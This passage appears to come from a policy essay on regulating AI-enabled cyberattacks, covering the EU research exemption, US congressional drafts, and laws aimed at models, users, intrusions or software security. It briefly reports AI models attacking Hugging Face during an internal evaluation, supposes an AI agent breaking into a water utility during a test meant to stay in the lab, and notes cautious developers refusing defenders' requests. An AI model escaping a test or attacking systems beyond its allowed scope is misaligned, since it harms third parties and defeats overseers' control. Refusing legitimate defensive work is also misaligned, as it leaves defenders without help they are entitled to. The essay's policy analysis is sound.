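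The act also has a gap before release, because it exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers a test that escapes onto the internet. The Commission's power to withdraw a model also has little effect once people have downloaded its parameters.

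### Bills in Congress

The United States had no comparable statute in autumn 2026, though several drafts were circulating. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of damage above about $1 billion.

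That threshold would cover something like NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and cost companies worldwide an estimated $10 billion. It would probably not cover a gang that uses a code model to extort one hospital after another, unless regulators counted the attacks together.

Senators from both parties discussed a stricter bill in September. It would have imposed a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof of those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), and the government could have blocked unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

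With a duty of care, lawmakers don't have to define offensive capability in advance. The standard can adapt as models improve, since what was reasonable in 2026 may be careless in 2028. But developers would learn exactly what the duty requires only when an official or a judge decided a case, and a cautious company might therefore refuse more requests from defenders.

Advocacy groups wanted companies to have less discretion. In an open letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws (ARI, 2026). Anthropic had itself proposed in June that Congress require independent testing and let the government block dangerous releases, with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among the risks covered (Quartz, 2026). By the end of September, however, the Senate talks had stalled, and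 it was unclear whether negotiators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### What a law can attach to

Most of the recent laws apply to the model, while others apply to the person using it, the break-in, or the software under attack. If a criminal used a code model to break into a town's water utility through a known flaw in an old router, each kind of law would apply at a different point.

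A law about the model would apply first, before the criminal typed anything. Only a few companies can train the strongest models, so a government can test each model and require safeguards that then apply to millions of users. No other approach can prevent so much harm with so few inspections. But the utility's defenders use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so a strict rule would take it from them too. And a domestic licence requirement has no effect if the criminal uses a foreign open-weight model.

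A law that regulates users can allow the utility's security contractor access that it denies the criminal. The Wassenaar exemptions of 2017 and the partial release of Mythos 5 both took this approach after broader rules had failed. It is hard, however, to choose a test that predicts what people will do. Nationality is the easiest test to write into an export rule, but it predicts behavior badly. Companies already vet users with better tests, such as professional records and proof of permission, but these are slow, and a law that required them would still not reach people who run a model on their own computers.

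The break-in itself is the easiest part to define. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access without authorisation, whatever tools the intruder used. A court can examine the contractor's signed agreement with the utility, which isn't available to a classifier. Some countries also punish supplying hacking tools, but judges have kept those laws narrow. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court held that such a law covers only programs made for committing crime, not all programs suitable for it. In June, President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritise intrusions that use AI, so punishing the break-in already has official backing.

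Criminal prosecution mostly comes after an attack has cut off the water, and the intruder may live in a country that won't extradite him. It also depends on a guilty mind. If a company's AI agent breaks into the water utility during a test that was meant to stay in the laboratory, prosecutors may struggle to find a person who intended the break-in.

A law about the software's security doesn't need to distinguish attackers from defenders. Once the router's maker has repaired the flaw and the utility has installed the repair, nobody can use the flaw against the utility, even an attacker with an unrestricted model outside the law's reach. I expect this approach to become more valuable as open-weight models improve, because it is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on controlling attackers or their tools.

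The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to sell them without known exploitable flaws and to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A separate directive applies product liability to software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, so people injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence. The United States has no general equivalent, and software licences there usually disclaim most liability. The June order creates a federal clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of flaws, but it puts no duty on the companies that wrote the flawed software.

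The main weakness of this approach is that a legal duty to repair flaws doesn't provide the people to do it. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts volunteers who maintain free software, since fines would only drive them away, but much of the backlog of flaws is in their projects. Companies that build those projects into their own products have to deal with the flaws instead. The act's main duties also don't start until December 2027 and mostly don't cover products sold before then, so the utility's old router would stay as it is until somebody paid to replace it.
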